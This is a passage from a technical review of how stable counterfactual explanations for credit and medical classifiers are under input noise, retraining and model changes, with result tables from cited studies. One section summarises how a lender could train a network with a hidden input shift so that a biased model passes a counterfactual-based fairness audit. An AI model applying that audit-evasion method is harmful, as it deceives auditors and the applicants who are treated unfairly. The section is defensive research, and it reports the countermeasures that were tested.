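The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the inputs. The plausible ones, which had to lie where real examples of the target class are common, moved less in all nine comparisons. The reduction was about 75 to 80 per cent for wine but only 4 to 14 per cent for the other two datasets. Medians also don't capture rare large jumps, which the two applicants with different advice would notice.

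### How far an answer can jump

A proximity guarantee limits how far the counterfactual can jump, though it does not prevent jumps. Artelt and colleagues show that if the nearest counterfactual is at distance D and the input moves by at most ε, the new nearest counterfactual lies within 2D + 2ε of the old one. The old counterfactual is at most D + ε from the new input, and the new one is no farther because it is the nearest, so the two are at most twice that distance apart. When the input moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the limit is 4.02 and the actual jump is 4.

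The argument holds only for the nearest counterfactual, so it does not cover DeepFool, which is not guaranteed to find it. When the input moves from −0.51 to −0.49, the counterfactual would move by at most 1.02 under the argument, but DeepFool's answer jumps by 4.

Exact methods also keep the distance to the answer stable when the answer's location jumps. If the applicant's input changes slightly, the old answer still works and is farther away by at most the size of that change. Leofante and Potyka use this to prove that the smallest distance never changes by more than the input does. DeepFool has no such limit, and changing the input by 0.02 raised its distance from 0.49 to 3.49.

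Xu and Wu (2024), in *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms*, argue that this stability of distance is the fairer test of a method. The shape of the boundary can force the nearest point to jump, and they see little reason to count that against the algorithm.

It is less clear whether a jump in location is unfair. Artelt and colleagues treat local instability as a measure of unfairness between similar people. Jiang and colleagues distinguish instability from unfairness, because fairness in this field usually means that similar people face similarly difficult changes, even if they are advised to change different things. Measured by distance, the exact method treats the applicants at 0.99 and 1.01 equally, since both have to move 1.99, while DeepFool treats those at −0.51 and −0.49 very unequally. Equal distances can still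 require unequal effort, though, if one person has to earn more and the other has to retrain.

Stability isn't always desirable. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers studying how climate change affects sea turtles may want the explanation to respond to small changes in temperature.

### Returning several answers

Leofante and Potyka consider a guarantee that a method's answer never moves more than k times as far as the input, for some fixed k. A method that returns only the nearest point cannot provide this guarantee. When the input to the one-input network moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the answer moves 200 times as far, and when the input moves from 0.999 to 1.001, the answer moves 2,000 times as far. In Leofante and Potyka's example, the refused region is a ball of radius r. Two applicants on opposite sides of its centre can be arbitrarily close together, but their nearest approved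 points are 2r apart.

Their remedy is to return every valid input whose distance is within a tolerance τ of the minimum. With τ = 0.1, the one-input network gives these sets:

| Input | Answers on the left | Answers on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −1.10 to −1 | 3 to 3.08 |
| 1.01 | −1.08 to −1 | 3 to 3.10 |

The maximum set distance is now 0.02, whereas a single answer would have moved by 4. Leofante and Potyka prove that the nearest answer for one input is also in the set for any input of the same class less than τ/2 away. Such a change in the input can increase the distance to the old answer by less than τ/2 and reduce the minimum distance by less than τ/2, so the old answer is still within τ of the minimum.

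Answers other than the nearest are less stable. At 0.95, the point 3 is only just within the tolerance. At 0.94 it falls outside, and the maximum set distance between these two inputs is 2. The instability remains, but it now affects only the second-best advice.

Such sets are infinite when features are continuous, so Leofante and Potyka approximate them in three steps:

1. Find the people in the data who received the other decision, and keep the 50 or 1,000 nearest to the applicant, depending on the dataset.
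2. Go through them from nearest to farthest, and keep each one only if it lies in a sufficiently different direction from those already kept.
3. On the straight line from the applicant to each remaining person, use binary search to find where the decision changes.

They compared their method with DiCE on small neural networks, allowing up to five counterfactuals per person. They explained an input, added normally distributed noise to get a second input of the same class, and explained that one too. The table gives results under L2, and each cell lists the result for their method first and for DiCE second.

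| Data | Average set distance | Maximum set distance | Distance from the original | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.24, 0.38 | 0.52, 1.06 | 0.02, 75 |
| NO2 | 0.07, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.26 | 0.31, 0.80 | 0.02, 129 |
| News popularity | 0.21, 0.61 | 0.52, 0.94 | 0.75, 1.47 | 0.30, 340 |

The new method's sets changed at most about half as much as DiCE's by the average measure, and the method was thousands of times faster on two datasets. But DiCE's answers were about twice as far from the original input, and distant answers can change more, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing diverse answers. When Leofante and Potyka left out the binary search, the average set distances hardly changed. This is probably because both searches draw on the same fixed list of real people, so similar applicants get many of the same ones.

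Wang and colleagues also use fixed targets, but take them from expert knowledge. Their method moves an abnormal feature to the nearest end of its normal range, so patients with body-mass indexes of 40 and 39 both get a target of 24.9. The method looks for minimal groups of features whose correction changes the decision, and returns each group as a separate explanation. Fixed targets can make the change larger than necessary, because a patient whose result would change at an index of 30 still gets a target of 24.9. The method also assumes that abnormal features caused the bad result.

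### Models trained to make explanations jump

A lender could create jumps on purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to favour men but also pass an audit. The auditor runs a counterfactual method on refused men and women and compares how far each group has to move on average. The lender trains a network together with a small fixed change δ. The network makes these averages look similar, but when the lender adds δ to a man's data before the search, the search finds a much closer counterfactual. In one example, δ changed the man's age by half a year.

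The training has two stages. The first finds a small δ that gets members of the favoured group approved, while keeping the network accurate. The second fixes δ and adjusts the network so that ordinary searches give both groups similar distances, but searches that start from the shifted data give the favoured group short distances. To make this adjustment, the lender has to know how the search's answer changes when the network's weights change. Slack and colleagues calculate this without the search's code, by using the fact that the gradient of the search's objective is zero where the search ends.

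They trained networks with four layers of 200 units against four gradient-based methods. One dataset, Communities and Crime, describes American communities with 99 numerical features. The favoured group in this dataset was communities without a Black majority. The table shows the average distance to the counterfactual.

| Method | Other group | Favoured group | Favoured group, using δ | Reduction |
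|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
| The same with a sparsity term | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
| Guided by typical examples | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

The manipulated networks were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. On the German Credit data, Slack and colleagues report that distances fell by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, but the average distances they print imply factors of 1.6 to 3.0. For two of the methods on this dataset, the input change δ totalled more than two standard deviations across the features, which is not slight.

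Slack and colleagues measured the distances in the δ column from the favoured group's real data, so the close answers were already available to these communities and the ordinary search had missed them. An exact method would have returned answers at most 1.8 away on average in the first row, without any δ, and the lender could not have hidden them. The one-input network has the same fault by accident. From −0.49, DeepFool returns 3, which is 3.49 away. Shifting the input by −0.02 first makes it return −1, which is 0.51 from the original input.

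Slack and colleagues therefore call for explanations that are guaranteed to be optimal. This would be hard to guarantee for their own networks, because they use smooth tanh units, which the exact mixed-integer encoding of ReLU units does not cover.

They also tested simpler defences on Communities and Crime, training a new network against each rule for starting the search. Starting the search of Wachter and colleagues at a random point lowered the reduction from 20.1 times to 4.3 times. Starting from the person's own data with normal noise added lowered it to 1.2 times, but the lender's network was then 75.3 per cent accurate, compared with 81.2 per cent for the ordinary network. Starting from the average approved input hardly helped, leaving the reduction at 16.9 times. Smaller networks were harder to manipulate, but using a quarter of the parameters lowered accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent.

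### Carrying out the change imprecisely

The bank's nearest counterfactual asks for £6,000 more income and £8,000 more savings. An applicant who manages £5,900 and £7,900 gets another refusal. The nearest counterfactual has no margin for error, because it lies on the boundary. If the applicant's errors in income and savings are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of £1,000 each, half of all attempts will fail. Going further in the same direction helps:

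| L2 distance from the original | Share of attempts that fail |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.04 | 35% |
| 1.16 | 5% |
| 1.23 | 1% |

*Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) calls this share the recourse invalidation rate. "Failure rate" is clearer here, because "invalidation" could also refer to a counterfactual that stops working when the bank retrains its model. An earlier method, PROBE, lets the user choose a maximum failure rate and penalises any excess over it. But PROBE's approximation of the failure rate can be too low, so its counterfactuals may fail more often than the user allowed.

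Guyomard and colleagues designed CROCO to replace this approximation with an upper limit on the failure rate. It makes many noisy copies of the altered input and averages the model's refusal probabilities for them to get Θ. If the model approves only when the probability of approval is above 0.5, every copy that fails has a refusal probability of at least 0.5, so the failure rate cannot exceed 2Θ. Unlike a count of failures, Θ changes smoothly, so a gradient search can reduce it.

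A finite number of copies gives only an estimate of Θ, so CROCO adds a safety margin m to it. With K copies, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 2(Θ + m) is at most exp(−2m²K). Guyomard and colleagues use 500 copies and m = 0.1, which makes this bound about 1 in 22,000.

With these settings, the limit is always at least 2 × 0.1, so CROCO cannot certify a failure rate below 20 per cent, although the tests included targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent. Reducing m to 0.01 would remove most of this problem but would require 50,000 copies for the same confidence. In addition, the proof holds only for an altered input chosen before the copies are drawn, but the search uses its copies to decide where to stop. Checking the final altered input on fresh copies would fix this.

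Guyomard and colleagues compared CROCO with PROBE and the method of Wachter and colleagues on three datasets, using a ReLU network for each. They generated 500 counterfactuals for each combination of four noise levels and seven targets. On Give Me Some Credit, CROCO's counterfactuals were closer and less likely to fail than PROBE's at every noise level. The same was true on COMPAS, except at the lowest noise level, where CROCO's counterfactuals failed less often but were farther away. On Adult, PROBE sometimes missed its targets. The method of Wachter and colleagues, which doesn't allow for error, almost always had the highest failure rate. Distances increased with noise on all three datasets.

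A bank may prefer a guarantee against every error up to a given size. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi, 2022) proves one for linear classifiers. If the altered input must score at least 1 instead of 0, no error with an L2 length below 1/‖w‖ can reverse the decision. For the bank, ‖w‖ is 5, so the applicant moves a distance of 1.2 and can then miss the target by up to £2,000 in any direction. On a linear score, each extra pound of protection requires moving one pound further.

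For neural networks, Jiang and colleagues describe two ways to measure this margin. One runs an adversarial attack on the counterfactual and records the smallest error it finds that makes the counterfactual invalid. The other uses a verifier to prove that no error within a given distance makes it invalid. Attacks can overestimate the margin for the same reason they can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

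### Running the same search twice

Random starts help a search find closer answers, but they can make it less repeatable. On the one-input network, a search from a random point between −1 and 1 returns −1 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise. Two runs for the same applicant therefore give different answers 37.5 per cent of the time. If each run keeps the closest answer from ten starts, this falls to about 11 per cent. DeepFool, started at the applicant's own data, always returns the same answer, which can be wrong. An exact method is repeatable unless several answers are equally near or the solver's tolerance allows more than one.

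Wang and colleagues list other sources of variation, including random sampling, random selection in genetic algorithms, and settings such as the step size and the stopping rule. Fixing the random seed makes the answer repeatable but no less arbitrary.

In practice the variation may be small. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) tests models that predict how students will do in online courses. For each course, it explained the predictions for the same 100 students five times, changing the random seed for the counterfactual search each time. The features' importance scores varied much less than when the seed for training the model changed, and hardly at all for two courses. But stable importance scores do not guarantee identical advice.

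### What a fair comparison needs

Few studies directly compare the stability of attacks and counterfactual methods. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran both on the same models and people, with the same L2 distance, but they measured how similar the outputs were and did not change the inputs. High average agreement does not show that two methods are equally stable, because their outputs can be similar for most people and still change abruptly at different inputs.

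The one-input network suggests that the algorithm will matter more than its purpose. The gradient search of Wachter and colleagues follows the slope as DeepFool does, so both change direction at −0.5. Exact methods jump at 1, whether their designers built them for attacks or for explanations. Testing this on real data would require several controls:

- Both methods should explain the same inputs to the same trained model, and be free to change the same features. Otherwise an attack might alter a person's age while the counterfactual method could not.
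- Both should minimise the same distance, and the researcher should use that distance to measure the movement of the answers.
- The comparison should match answers by how far they are from the original, since distant answers can jump further and a constant answer never moves. Plotting instability against distance, as Guyomard and colleagues do for failure rates, would show both at once.
- Each method should run from several random starts, including repeated runs on the unchanged input. The variation between those runs has nothing to do with the input and should not count as input instability.
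- The results should include the share of people for whom each method found a valid answer. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) warns that robustness scores for changed models look too good without this share and the distance, and a method that skips difficult inputs could look stable for the same reason.
- The largest jumps need reporting alongside the average. With noise of at most 0.01, the exact answer on the one-input network jumps only for inputs within 0.01 of 1, so a median over many inputs would be close to zero even though a few people received completely different advice.

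## Stability when the model is retrained

If a bank advises an applicant to save more, doing so may take a year, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. The refused applicant's nearest approved point is (1.6, 1.3), where the score is zero. If retraining moves the constant in the score from −10 to −10.5, that point scores −0.5 and the bank refuses again. If the applicant had gone 10 per cent further in the same direction, to (1.66, 1.38), the new score would be zero and the bank would approve the loan.

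The invalidation rate of an altered input is the share of retrained models that no longer give it the intended decision. The rate depends on what the retraining changes. Suppose retraining adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the constant in the bank's model and leaves the weights unchanged. The nearest approved point then has an invalidation rate of 50 per cent, because the constant falls in half of the retrained models and any fall leads to a refusal. Making the change to the input 10 per cent larger lowers the rate to 16 per cent, and making it 20 per cent larger lowers the rate to about 2 per cent.

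With real networks, the share of altered inputs that stay valid after retraining can be much lower than 50 per cent. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, searched for the smallest L2 changes on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. When they retrained the network with new random starting weights, only 13.5 per cent of the altered inputs stayed valid. A likely reason is that a search for the smallest change finds places where the network's boundary happens to come unusually close to the applicant, for instance because the network has overfitted a few training examples. Retraining usually changes where this happens.

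Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, point out that a lender may want to change its advice to applicants after a major economic shift. Their concern is routine retraining on similar data. They also consider a simple alternative, in which the lender records its past advice and honours it whatever the new model decides. They object that this needs a lot of storage, and that the lender might approve one applicant because of past advice while refusing another who is almost identical.

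### Why going further can fail in a deep network

With a linear score there is only one boundary, so every step past it adds protection. A network can approve a region with an edge on the far side as well. Consider

f(x) = x − 3 − 3·max(0, x − 4)

The score rises until x = 4, where it is 1, then falls by 2 for each further unit. The network therefore approves inputs from 3 to 4.5. For an applicant at 0, the nearest approved input is 3. If retraining lowers the constant by 0.5, the approved range shrinks to between 3.5 and 4.25. An applicant who moved to 3 is then refused, one who moved to 4 is still approved, and one who moved to 4.4 is refused.

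Black, Fredrikson and colleagues prove a general version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021). Under mild conditions, some point is at least as far from one boundary as the starting point was, but lies exactly on another. Their proof assumes that the two boundaries are at right angles. At other angles, the move away from the first boundary has to be large enough. They conclude that distance from the original input reliably indicates stability only for linear models.

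### Retraining with a new seed or one example fewer

Black and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets (German Credit, Taiwanese Credit and HELOC) and three medical ones, which contain brain recordings of seizures, fetal heart traces (CTG) and doses of the drug warfarin. For each dataset, they trained a base network with one to three hidden layers and computed counterfactuals for the test examples. They then trained 100 more networks that differed only in the random seed for the starting weights, and another 100 that kept the starting weights but left out one training example.

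Removing even one training example invalidated many counterfactuals. On German Credit, which had a training set of 700 people, it invalidated between 28 and 41 per cent of the counterfactuals from methods that only minimise distance. The worst result was on the seizure data, where 94 per cent of one method's counterfactuals failed, both with new seeds and with one example removed.

The study is the closest evidence on how attacks and counterfactual methods compare under retraining, although Black and colleagues present all their baselines as counterfactual methods. According to their appendix, they used attack software or algorithms for the three that only minimise distance. Two use a penalty attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one favouring small L1 changes and the other small L2 changes. The third runs projected gradient descent with a growing budget until the decision changes.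 The other two look for inputs near the real data. Van Looveren and Klaise's method adds a term to the penalty that pulls the search towards typical examples. A method based on earlier work by Pawelczyk and colleagues compresses each input with an autoencoder, tries 1,280 random codes nearby and keeps the closest one that changes the decision.

The table gives the average L2 distance and the invalidation rate after retraining with new seeds. The last column is for Black and colleagues' own method, Stable Neighbor Search, starting from the results of projected gradient descent.

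| Dataset | L2 penalty attack | Projected gradient descent | Van Looveren and Klaise | Autoencoder | Stable Neighbor Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.49, 56% | 1.02, 61% | 5.37, 40% | 7.15, 35% | 3.03, 12% |
| Seizures | 8.23, 77% | 1.36, 94% | 8.40, 54% | 13.66, 11% | 3.60, 16% |
| CTG | 0.06, 49% | 0.08, 9% | 0.11, 18% | 1.07, 6% | 0.22, 0% |
| Warfarin | 0.54, 30% | 0.31, 12% | 1.03, 25% | 2.62, 1% | 0.50, 2% |
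| HELOC | 0.11, 61% | 0.32, 11% | 0.45, 34% | 1.35, 15% | 1.79, 0% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 2.65, 72% | 0.75, 24% | 2.82, 53% | 4.24, 20% | 2.78, 11% |

The autoencoder method looks the most stable of the four baselines, but its counterfactuals were 4 to 13 times as far away as those from projected gradient descent. It also often failed to find a counterfactual. On Taiwanese Credit it succeeded for only 14 per cent of people, so its 20 per cent invalidation rate applies only to them. Black and colleagues left the L1 penalty attack out of their seizure results because its success rate was also only 14 per cent.

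Projected gradient descent and Van Looveren and Klaise's method are easier to compare because both found a counterfactual for everyone on HELOC and Taiwanese Credit. On both datasets, projected gradient descent returned closer inputs, and retraining invalidated less than half as many of them. It did worse on German Credit and much worse on the seizure data. So explanations that stay near the data are not always more stable than those found by an attack. The attack-style searches all stop soon after crossing the boundary, but how much this matters varies greatly between datasets.

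The distances also show that some "minimum cost" searches only loosely minimise distance. On German Credit, the L2 penalty attack is meant to minimise L2 distance, but it returned inputs more than four times as far away as those from projected gradient descent. The more distant inputs were hardly more stable.

Black and colleagues tested the link between distance and stability by fitting a straight line that predicts each counterfactual's invalidation rate from its distance. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was between 0.01 and 0.06 on five datasets and 0.17 on HELOC, so a bank cannot pick out the stable suggestions by choosing the distant ones. Because the regression pools all the methods, it does not show how much one applicant would gain by going further in a given direction. Some extra distance still seems to be necessary, since Stable Neighbor Search always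 ended up further away on average than the search it started from.

### Stable Neighbor Search

Black and colleagues looked for a better guide than distance to whether a counterfactual will survive retraining. They argue that it is more likely to survive if the network is confident about it and the output changes slowly around it. The standard measure of how fast the output changes is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of distance within a region. They prove that a smaller constant limits how much retraining the last layer can change the network's average gradient. They acknowledge that the theorem covers only that layer and does not bound the invalidation rate.

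The method turns this idea into a search in several steps:

1. Take a valid counterfactual from any method, and allow the search to move within a fixed L2 distance of it.
2. Aim for the point with the highest value of σ(x′) − K, where σ is the network's confidence in the desired decision, from 0 to 1, and K is the Lipschitz constant of σ near x′.
3. Estimate K by the steepest gradient on the straight line from the zero input to x′.
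4. Because optimising a gradient requires costly second derivatives, replace it with a simpler quantity, the rate at which confidence changes along that line.
5. Replace this in turn with the average confidence along the line, which is high if confidence rises early and then stays level. Black and colleagues drop the separate term for confidence at x′, since raising the average tends to raise it too.

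The final search therefore maximises

∫₀¹ σ(t·x′) dt

which Black and colleagues approximate with 10 points on the line and 200 gradient steps.

The last steps are shortcuts and can change the answer. Suppose the one-input network above turns its score s into the confidence 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Among its approved inputs, σ − K is highest at x = 4, where the score peaks. But the average confidence along the line from zero is 0.32 at x = 4 and 0.35 at x = 4.5, because confidence between 4 and 4.5 is still higher than over the long refused stretch before x = 4. The simplified search would therefore pick 4.5, the least stable choice available.

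The case for the method therefore rests on its results, which are strong. Starting from projected gradient descent, it cut the invalidation rate with new seeds from 61 to 12 per cent on German Credit and from 94 to 16 per cent on the seizure data. Starting from the L2 penalty attack, it cut the rate on HELOC from 61 per cent to zero, though the average distance rose from 0.11 to 1.71. Hamman and colleagues later ran the method on three of the same datasets, and at least 97 per cent of its counterfactuals survived retraining.

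### Sampling the neighbourhood of a counterfactual

Many lenders use ensembles of decision trees, which have no gradients because their output moves in jumps. Dutta and colleagues estimate stability for these by sampling. They make 1,000 noisy copies of the altered input, run the model on each, and compute

R = average output − standard deviation of the outputs

where an output above 0.5 means approval. Suppose a model gives an altered input an output of 0.9, and gives five nearby copies 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.74 and the standard deviation 0.32, so R is only 0.42. An input whose copies all get 0.75 has an R of 0.75, although the model is less confident about the input itself.

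Dutta and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance of invalidation for real people in the data whose R is at least τ, with τ above 0.5:

probability of refusal ≤ V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²)

The proof assumes that the retrained models' outputs for that person have an average higher than R and a standard deviation of at most V. With τ = 0.7, the limit is about 6 per cent when V = 0.05 and 20 per cent when V = 0.1. A bank cannot determine V from its current model. It could estimate V by retraining many times, but it could then count the refusals directly.

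Dutta and colleagues' algorithm, RobX, starts from any method's counterfactual and moves it towards real approved people with a high R until its own R is high enough. The result usually lies between real people, so the proof does not strictly cover it. In tests, they trained a model on half the data and retrained it on the other half with a changed setting. On HELOC under L1, 18.7 per cent of an existing method's counterfactuals stayed valid, and RobX raised this to 100 per cent. The distance also rose, from 0.19 to 1.55, though they describe the increase as slight.

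They also tried simply moving the counterfactuals further, by requiring an output above 0.75 instead of 0.5. With a second method on HELOC, this raised validity from 29.5 to 98.9 per cent at a distance of 1.13, compared with 1.52 for RobX. But a standard outlier test classed about two thirds of these high-output counterfactuals as unlike the real data, compared with about 5 per cent of RobX's.

### A probabilistic guarantee for neural networks

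Hamman and colleagues adapted the measure to neural networks. For k noisy copies xᵢ of an altered input x, they define stability as

R = average of ( m(xᵢ) − γ·‖x − xᵢ‖ )

where m is the current network's output and γ is a Lipschitz constant that holds for every retrained network. The second term allows for the most that any such network's output could differ between x and the copy. They prove that the new network's output at x is at least R − ε with a probability of at least

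1 − exp( −kε² / (8(γₘ + γ)²σ²) )

Here γₘ is the current network's Lipschitz constant, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ε is a margin. If R − ε is at least 0.5, the altered input will probably stay valid.

The guarantee applies to what Hamman and colleagues call naturally occurring model change. The average output of the retrained networks must equal the current network's output at every input, and their outputs must vary little on realistic inputs. The weights may change by any amount. This is sensible because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes many weights without changing any decision.

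The theorem also requires that, averaged over the neighbourhood of x, each retrained network's output differ from the current one's by less than some ε′, and that the margin ε be more than twice ε′. If retraining can shift the neighbourhood's average output by 0.2, the margin must exceed 0.4 and R must exceed 0.9. Taking more copies makes the probability approach 1 but does not reduce the required margin. The theorem's conclusion about x itself therefore depends on an assumption that the output is stable on average around x.

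The penalty in R is also large when there are many features. In a dataset with 23 features, the noise level that Hamman and colleagues used puts a copy about 0.47 from x on average. If γ is 1, R cannot exceed about 0.53, even if the network's output is 1 (certain approval) everywhere near x. In practice γ is usually unknown, so Hamman and colleagues replace γ·‖x − xᵢ‖ with the observed difference |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|. Their algorithm, T-Rex, uses this version, which their theorem does not cover.

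T-Rex follows the gradient of the relaxed measure until that measure reaches a chosen threshold. The table gives the L2 distance and the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid on 50 networks retrained with new starting weights.

| Method | HELOC | German Credit | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 0.11, 13.5% | 0.48, 26.6% | 0.08, 19.7% |
| T-Rex | 0.29, 98.5% | 1.20, 99.2% | 0.42, 100% |
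| Stable Neighbor Search | 0.31, 97.9% | 1.44, 99.9% | 1.07, 100% |
| Nearest approved person | 0.56, 51.1% | 2.50, 95.3% | 0.15, 70.5% |

On HELOC and German Credit, counterfactuals two or three times as far away as the nearest one were almost completely stable if the method chose the direction well. On the same datasets, the nearest real person whom the model had approved was farther from the applicant and less stable as a counterfactual. These results concern accidental changes to the model. Hamman and colleagues also prove that no counterfactual is safe from a deliberate change, because someone can always build a model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but reverses the decision at the counterfactual.

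### Guarantees against every small change of the weights

Other methods protect against the worst case within a set limit on how much the model changes. An altered input is Δ-robust if it stays valid for every model whose parameters each differ from the current ones by at most a fixed amount. Some versions limit the total change instead. If each of the bank's two weights and its constant may change by up to 0.1, the score at (1.6, 1.3) could fall by as much as 0.1 × (1.6 + 1.3 + 1) = 0.39. Going about 8 per cent further than the nearest approved point makes up for the worst such change. A mixed-integer solver can check Δ-robustness for ReLU networks. In their 2024 survey, Jiang and colleagues list 18 methods aimed at changes to the model. Eight of these offer some proof of robustness, one of them only for linear models.

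*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) is a software library that gives nine robust methods and four ordinary ones a common interface. Researchers had previously written mostly incompatible code, which made the methods hard to compare. The demonstration uses a network with eight hidden units on 102 inputs from radar data with 34 features.

| Method | Average L2 distance | Δ-robust | Seconds |
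|---|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest counterfactual | 2.95 | 0% | 3.4 |
| Nearest real example | 5.76 | 51.6% | 0.2 |
| MCER | 4.84 | 64.8% | 137.6 |
| PROPLACE | 6.02 | 100% | 12.9 |
| RNCE | 6.03 | 100% | 3.9 |
| STCE, based on the sampling measures above | 7.30 | 100% | 39.7 |

The exact method scored zero because its answers lie on the boundary or extremely close to it, so some tiny change to the weights will almost always reverse the decision. Full robustness required about twice the distance or more. But RNCE's answers were only 5 per cent further away than the nearest real example, and twice as likely to be robust.

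A Δ-robustness score of zero does not mean that retraining will invalidate every answer, since the score refers to the worst model within the limit. Nor does a high score mean that the answers will stay valid after retraining. *Robust to Which Model Change?* compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four datasets under eight kinds of model change. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change, which is a problem for any bank that wants to choose one method in advance. Guarantees for bounded changes to the parameters did little to predict what happened after retraining, which also limits newer proofs of the same general type. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026), for instance, derives a guarantee that a counterfactual stays valid under a change of a given size, so a user still has to know how large the change will be.

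### Asking many models at once

A more direct approach is to retrain the model many times in advance and recommend inputs on which the copies agree. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, do this with a method called CROCE:

1. Train 40 models on random resamples of the training data.
2. For each person in the data, average the 40 models' probabilities of approval. This average is the consensus.
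3. Train a generative model that estimates how common an input is among people with a given level of consensus.
4. For a refused applicant, search for the smallest L1 change that leads to a reasonably common input at a consensus of at least γ.

The user chooses γ for each explanation without retraining anything. Kostrzewa and colleagues describe γ both as the minimum share of models that agree and as the minimum average probability, but the two can differ considerably. If 40 per cent of the models assign approval a probability of 1 and the rest assign it just under one half, the average is almost 0.7, although most of the models would predict refusal.

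Each counterfactual was tested on 30 models trained on resamples of data held out from the original model and the 40 copies. The table shows the results on HELOC for a neural network and for logistic regression. Each cell gives the L1 distance and the share of models on which the counterfactual was valid. BetaRCE is an earlier method that also uses a set of retrained models.

| Method | Neural network | Logistic regression |
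|---|---|---|
| RobX, lowest workable threshold | 1.39, 79% | 1.30, 43% |
| RobX, highest workable threshold | 3.35, 97% | 4.68, 100% |
| BetaRCE | 1.86, 79% | 2.70, 90% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 2.20, 93% | 3.38, 100% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.9 | 3.25, 98% | not the best setting |

With logistic regression, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 did not increase validity, which was 99.9 per cent at 0.7 and 99.8 per cent at 0.9. With the neural network, γ = 0.8 matched the 97 per cent validity of the cautious version of RobX at a shorter distance, 2.56 instead of 3.35. The advantage was smaller on a diabetes dataset, where 90 per cent of CROCE's neural-network counterfactuals stayed valid at a distance of 0.63, compared with 86 per cent of BetaRCE's at 0.62. That difference in validity is within the variation between repeated runs.

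A linear boundary does not guarantee that a counterfactual stays valid after retraining. With logistic regression, RobX at its lowest threshold failed on more than half the retrained models, although moving the counterfactuals further would have worked. Kostrzewa and colleagues attribute its weak results to poorly calibrated probabilities, which make a counterfactual look safer than it is.

CROCE has no formal guarantee, and it depends on the 40 copies being a fair sample of future models. The test models also came from resampling, so the experiment does not show how the method performs under a different kind of change, such as a new population of applicants.

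### Training the model to be more consistent

All these methods leave the model unchanged and search for a safer input. Another option is to train models whose explanations vary less. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* tried this with networks that predict students' results. With ordinary training, the importance of the time a student spent on videos in week 10 of one course ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 across five networks that differed only in their random seeds.

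The study then used two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, to generate altered student records, added these to the training data, and trained five new networks of each kind per course. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to students who pass and those who fail, stayed between 0.94 and 0.99. The counterfactual explanations became more consistent, with fewer important features and less variation between networks. This fits Black and colleagues' argument, because training on small attacks probably makes the output change more slowly around the training examples.

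Consistency also mattered to potential users of these explanations. In interviews, 15 learning scientists judged pairs of conflicting explanations, some attributed to two teaching assistants and others to two equally accurate models. As the conflict grew, they trusted fewer of the models, but their trust in the assistants stayed about the same.

According to the study, adversarially trained networks tend to overfit when there are few training examples, and one of its online courses had only 452 students. The study also measured whether the same features matter in different networks, which is a separate measure from the invalidation rate. For example, time spent on videos can matter in two networks that predict a pass at different numbers of hours.
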